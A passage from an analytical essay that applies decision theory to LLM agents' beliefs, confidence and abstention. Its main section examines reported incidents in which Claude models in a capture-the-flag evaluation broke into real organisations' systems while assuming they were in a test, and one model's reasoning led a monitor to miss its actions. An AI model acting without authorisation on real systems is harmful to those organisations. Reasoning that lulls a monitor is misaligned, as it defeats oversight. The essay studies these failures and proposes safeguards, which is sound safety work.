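Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the same task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and varied the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false.

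In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true, which they had not been asked. When the statement was false, they got the belief question right 25% of the time in those cases, compared with 76% in the others. Checking could have been a symptom of some other confusion, so Nguyen and Salim also told the models not to check. Average accuracy on false statements then rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

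The models therefore had most of the ability they seemed to lack, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to bring it out. An access table would list "report the user's belief" and "check the user's claim" in separate rows, and the usual wording often leads a model to perform the wrong one. KaBLE provides less evidence about what the models themselves know, because a model that denies that a user believes a false claim may still have its facts right.

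More recent models also answer unevenly. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a test that asks about the same belief in several ways and gives credit only if every answer is right. It reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and scores above 60 for Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3, and people score 87.5.

### Confidence and abstention

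An agent that can't recall a fact can still choose well if it knows how unsure it should be. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To choose well, the agent must also use its confidence when it acts.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and abstaining earns nothing. By the same rule as for the train and the taxi, the agent should answer only if its probability p of being right is high enough:

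p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and could either answer or abstain on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed significantly.

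The models were right to keep their confidence steady as the penalty rose, since a penalty is not evidence about the answer, but they should have abstained more often. If a model is 80% confident and the penalty is 100, answering has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2. The models would have avoided large losses by acting on their own stated confidence. Weatherson and an orthodox theorist would both object to answering at the same rate whatever the penalty. Weatherson would say that a high enough penalty stops you from knowing the answer, and an orthodox theorist would say that you still know it but shouldn't rely on it.

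Stated confidence is still related to what models do. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model first chose an answer. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and also asked it to rate its confidence in words and as a number. The model then either committed to its answer or abstained. Its reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

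The two results are compatible. Confidence could predict which questions a model will skip even if the model doesn't skip more of them when the penalty for mistakes rises. But a score that mainly predicts what the model will do next is a poor substitute for evidential probability, which should measure how well the evidence supports the answer.

Both experiments allowed only answering and abstaining, whereas an agent can often ask its user or look something up. How confident an agent should be before acting without checking also depends on how bad a mistake would be, as it did for the surgeon and the chart. So a model that ignores the penalty when deciding whether to abstain might also ignore it when deciding whether to check. This is only a guess, because checking is a different act and a model may have had much more training in it.

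### Do its acts match its probabilities?

The evidence on decisions is more favourable to the most capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict how a model would respond to 16 prompts about the same case. The cases, 500 of each kind, were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social science experiments with unknown results. The researchers asked for a probability in some prompts and, in others, for a decision such as whether to test the patient.

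Several of the decisions were the same in different words. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above a third, another might make a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, and another might offer a bet that could win twice as much as it could lose. Someone maximising expected utility would act in all three cases if the probability was above a third.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that:

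logit P(act | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). The ratio of α to β sets the threshold, and β sets how sharp it is. With a threshold of a third and a β of 5, the model would act 97% of the time when z is 0.5 and 3% of the time when z is 0.2. With a β of 1, it would act 67% and 33% of the time respectively, so its belief would predict its behaviour much less well.

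They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, whose decisions depended more on how the prompt framed the choice. The probabilities models stated in words were fairly good measures of z, especially for the most capable models.

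This can be consistent with the results on abstention because the tasks differed. Smolin and Wilder's models judged cases presented to them, while the models that ignored the penalties answered exam questions and judged their own answers. A model could act well on its uncertainty about a patient without doing the same when it is unsure of its own answers.

An agent's beliefs can predict its actions even when they are unreasonable, as when a man buys tin foil because he believes in Martians. These results support treating capable models as having credences, but knowledge-based decision theory also requires those credences to fit what the model knows.

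A model's probabilities can't fit perfectly if they contradict one another. If its probabilities for a share price rising and not rising add up to more than 1, it will overpay for a pair of bets that covers both outcomes. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a search for Dutch books in the forecasts of 15 models. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 questions about a share on each of 100 stock-days. On 48 of those stock-days, somebody could have made a sure profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked, and on six, at least 1%.

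The average profit was only about 0.2%, but this is far more than rounding could explain. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for noise, so a model could do well on their test and still be open to small Dutch books. But P(p | K) is always coherent when it is defined, so no single prior and knowledge set could have produced all of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts on those days.

### One knowledge set or many

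The simplest way to allow for patchy recall is to give each task c its own knowledge set, K_c, and to choose using P(p | K_c). A person like Jack needs this as much as GPT-5 does. With models, we also have to decide whose knowledge we are describing. Smolin and Wilder split a model's reasoning into branches partway through and found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as it deliberated. Two copies of one model may need different knowledge sets if they have reasoned differently or have different text in their context windows.

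Separate sets don't remove the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, because each K_c is still a set of states. Combining the sets can also leave no compatible state, as happens with Llama-3's answers about platypuses and mammals. A factive definition of knowledge would exclude the false claim that mammals never lay eggs, but the model would have to notice the conflict before it could reject the claim itself. In Rayo and Elga's theory, batches of obvious logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts, and a rational agent doesn't have to know every consequence of what it knows.

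Williamson accepts that you can't always tell what you know. But a language-model agent that has to decide whether to answer a question or search first needs some sign of whether it knows the answer, and its confidence is an unreliable sign.

A designer has a remedy that isn't available to Jack. She can have the agent write down what it finds, so that the same sentence is in the context window for every later question. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models given true, relevant evidence answered accurately and with high confidence. Irrelevant evidence, which shouldn't change a probability, made them less confident and less accurate, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. So the designer also has to choose what to leave out of the notes, even if everything the agent finds is true.

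## Which states an AI agent should keep in its decision table

An agent's instructions can mislead it even if everything it finds for itself is true. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could break into computers by having each one look for secret information on a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

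These models acted as if their decision tables had no column for a state in which the systems they reached were real.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic reported that the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. They had some reason to believe this, since they had been given a false description of their environment and such tests often include realistic details. On this account, the incidents look like mixed cases, in which the models were right that the companies in their tasks were fictional but wrong that everything else they could reach was simulated too.

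In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew part of this account. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. Yet when researchers showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the copies weren't given the earlier context, including the claim that there was no internet access.

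In another experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan and added clearer evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

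The other two models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

So we can't tell from the record what every model believed. We can start by supposing that an agent believes, through no fault of its own, that it is in a test, and then ask what changes if it has ignored evidence that it isn't.

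### Test or real

Suppose the agent can either continue an attack or first check whether the target is part of the exercise. Checking takes a little time, and the agent stops if the target turns out to be a real system.

| | Test | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | −1,000 |
| Check first | 0.9 | 0 |

Anthropic doesn't analyse the incidents this way, and the philosophers didn't write their theories for such incidents. The numbers and the comparison of the theories below are our own.

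If r is the probability that the system is real, the expected utilities are:

EU(carry on) = (1 − r) × 1 − r × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001r

EU(check first) = (1 − r) × 0.9 + r × 0 = 0.9 − 0.9r

Carrying on is better only if r is below 0.1/1,000.1, or about 1 in 10,000. So an agent that is almost certain it is in a test can still have good reason to check.

Anthropic reports that researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model for the probability that the target was real. It answered 5%. At that probability, carrying on is worth about −49 and checking about 0.86. When they asked why it was carrying on, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, but even at 1%, carrying on is worth about −9. The model's answers to such questions varied with the wording, so we shouldn't treat 5% as a measurement of its belief. Still, both estimates are far above the threshold for carrying on.

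### Each rule on a real system

Now suppose that the system is real, but everything the agent has seen so far fits the claim that it is offline.

Under knowledge-based decision theory, the agent has to keep the "real" column, because it isn't in a test and so can't know that it is in one. If its knowledge leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is real, it should check. In a genuine test, the same evidence might let it know that it was in a test, and it could then delete the column and carry on without checking. But if the agent can't tell these situations apart, it can't choose to check only when the system is real, just as the robot couldn't respond differently to a working sensor and a jammed one.

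On Dutant's theory, an agent's knowledge can support a falsehood. If the agent would know in the matching Good case that it was in a test, its knowledge also supports that claim here, where it is false, and the "real" column drops out of the table. Carrying on is then worth 1 and checking 0.9. The table therefore omits the loss of 1,000 that the agent is about to cause.

This result depends on evidence that consistently misleads the agent. Mythos 5 also encountered many signs that the internet was real. An agent that saw all those signs in a genuine test might not know it was in a test, and then its knowledge wouldn't support the claim. Dutant's theory could then restore the column, though perhaps only after the agent had done some damage.

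Practical adequacy sets a stricter standard. The agent may treat "this is a test" as true only if its probability is above about 0.9999 on evidence that doesn't include that claim. One sentence in a prompt rarely justifies that much confidence, so the agent should keep the column for the state in which this isn't a test, and check which state it is in.

An agent that knows only a range of probabilities could use Hurwicz's rule, which gives a fixed weight to the worst case. Suppose it knows that r is between 0 and 0.05. Carrying on then has an expected utility between −49.05 and 1, and checking has one between 0.855 and 0.9. The agent should check unless it gives the worst case a weight below 0.002. If it knew instead that r was below 1 in 20,000, carrying on would be better at any weight.

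| Rule | Keeps the "real" column? | Advice on the real system | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Check, if r is above 1 in 10,000 | The agent thinks it knows it is in a test |
| Support | Not if the evidence misleads it | Carry on | The table omits the actual loss |
| Practical adequacy | Yes, unless a test is over 99.99% likely | Check | The agent underestimates r |
| Range of probabilities | Yes, if r could be above 0 | Check, unless the worst case has almost no weight | The true r is outside the range |

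An agent can apply practical adequacy or the rule for ranges without first working out whether it is in the Good case or the Bad case, which is an advantage over the knowledge-based rule. But the agent still needs a sensible estimate of r, and Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when someone challenged its plan.

### What the table leaves out

The table treats every real system as forbidden, but a real company might have agreed to take part. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that its target had agreed. When researchers asked what the target was, it gave on average a 27% probability to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company working with the organisers and 25% to an unrelated company.

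| | Built for the exercise | Real, with permission | Real, without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 1 | −1,000 |
| Check first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With these probabilities, carrying on has an expected value of about 0.74 − 250, or −249, and checking has one of about 0.67. The model had good evidence that the company was real, but that evidence couldn't show which of the last two columns matched the actual situation.

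Its behaviour partly fits this table. According to Anthropic, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company was real barely changed this rate, but adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut it to about 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to 0%. The model could respond to a lack of permission, but it rarely checked whether it had permission, raising the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

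The table also needs a row for stopping, because checking can fail. When researchers replayed the internal research model's investigation of its surroundings, 75% of the time it wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. If checking misses a real system that often, its value on a real system falls from 0 to 0.75 × −1,000 = −750. With r at 1%, checking is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 750, or about −6.6. Stopping is worth 0 in every column, so the agent should stop.

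Some of the models might have taken that option. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. A designer who leaves out the row for stopping may make an agent look for a target it would otherwise have left alone.

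### Was the agent rational, and was the act right?

If an agent blamelessly but wrongly believes that it is in a test, the New Evil Demon intuition implies that it is as rational as it would be in a genuine test. We can accept this and still criticise the agent for carrying on without checking. If its evidence puts the probability that the system is real above 1 in 10,000, it should check in both situations.

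Mythos 5 has a weaker defence than this imagined agent. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When the model saw signs of the real internet, it often treated them as features of an elaborate simulation. Reasoning this way doesn't produce knowledge, so it wouldn't excuse the model on Heil's account. Even a sincere belief that it was in a simulation wouldn't have made it rational to ignore a 5% chance that the target was real.

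Whether the act was right is a separate question. Breaking into an organisation without permission was wrong, whatever the model believed. A good outcome also doesn't show that an agent chose well. If the test had been properly sealed, the same plan would have harmed nobody, but it could still have been an irrational risk.

This makes simulations hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Some of these agents may have known they were in a simulation, while others may have assumed it because this let them continue. We can't tell which from the harmful acts alone, and only the second kind of agent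 would probably make the same choice on a real system.

### The price of checking

A designer has to choose a rule before she knows which tests someone will misconfigure, so she needs one that does well across all the tests, not just the three that went wrong.

She could make the agent check in every run, but small losses add up. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that led to break-ins. With the values in the first table, checking once in every run would have lowered the total value by about 0.1 × 141,000 = 14,100, while the six break-ins lowered it by about 6,000. On these numbers, never checking would have been better unless each break-in was at least as bad as −2,350.

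This agrees with the threshold, because six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, below 1 in 10,000. But an agent shouldn't keep using the average for all runs after it has learned something about its own run. Suppose that only one run in 100 reaches a system the task didn't mention, and that this group includes all six break-ins. The chance of a break-in within the group is then about 1 in 235. Checking only in these 1,410 runs would cost about 141 and, if the checks worked, avoid the loss of 6,000.

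An agent can change its behaviour like this only if it has kept the "real" column and given it a probability above 0. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and another with 0. Both should carry on at first. Both then see evidence that is 100 times more likely on a real system than in a test. The first agent's probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, so it should now check. The second agent's stays at 0, because conditionalising can't raise it. The second agent won't look for such evidence either, because in its table checking loses 0.1 and gains nothing.

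Dutant's theory avoids part of this problem by always returning to the original prior. But if the agent's knowledge still supports the claim that it is in a test, conditionalising on that claim again gives probability 0 to the possibility that the system is real. The designer would do better to give that state's column a small probability and let the agent ignore it while the expected loss from doing so is tiny.

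### How an agent can check

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called BlackSwan for acts that change something. The agent first predicts what the act will achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong. Next, it looks for evidence of them, using steps that change nothing. If it confirms any of them, it doesn't go ahead with the act.

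Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message from somebody who cancelled. If it considers how the list could be wrong, it has a reason to search the messages. Before choosing what to do, it would add a column to its decision table for the possibility that a listed guest didn't attend.

Oh and colleagues tested the procedure on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. An agent completed 84.7% of the harder tasks with BlackSwan and 58.4% when it acted without checking. ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an act's requirements are met, had a reported score of 69.8%. This is good evidence that agents can catch more of their own mistakes by looking for them, but the tasks didn't test whether an agent would recognise that it had left a simulation.

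BlackSwan would need changes before an agent could use it for the choice in our table. Under its procedure, an agent that can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion goes ahead. That makes sense if the suspicion is that a network might briefly fail, but failing to confirm that a system is real doesn't make the probability that it is real less than 1 in 10,000. The procedure also exempts acts that only read information, but reading someone's private records can do harm without changing anything.

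The agent also tests its suspicions in the same context where it proposed the act. Mythos 5's record suggests this is risky. Researchers reminded it to leave alone any system its task didn't name. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A separate copy of the model might judge the evidence more fairly, as long as it also knew what the task allowed.

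A separate checker can still adopt the agent's mistaken belief. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. If an agent writes that it is in a test, a checker should add to its knowledge that the agent wrote this, but not that the claim is true.

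Designers can also change what they tell the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, it can mislead the agent into deleting the "real" column. The first is an instruction, so it can't be false in the same way, and it still applies if a connection turns out to be open. Anthropic also advises testers to state which systems and actions the exercise permits, which would help with Opus 4.7's mistake.

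Accurate information about internet access doesn't by itself prevent unauthorised actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate evaluation, and Anthropic reports that the model still took unauthorised actions. So the company also recommends monitors that can end a run, and wants testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, which they can do without relying on the agent's view of its situation. If their checks bring the chance that a system is real below 1 in 10,000, the agent can carry on without checking, but it should keep the column for that state in case it later finds evidence that the testers missed something.
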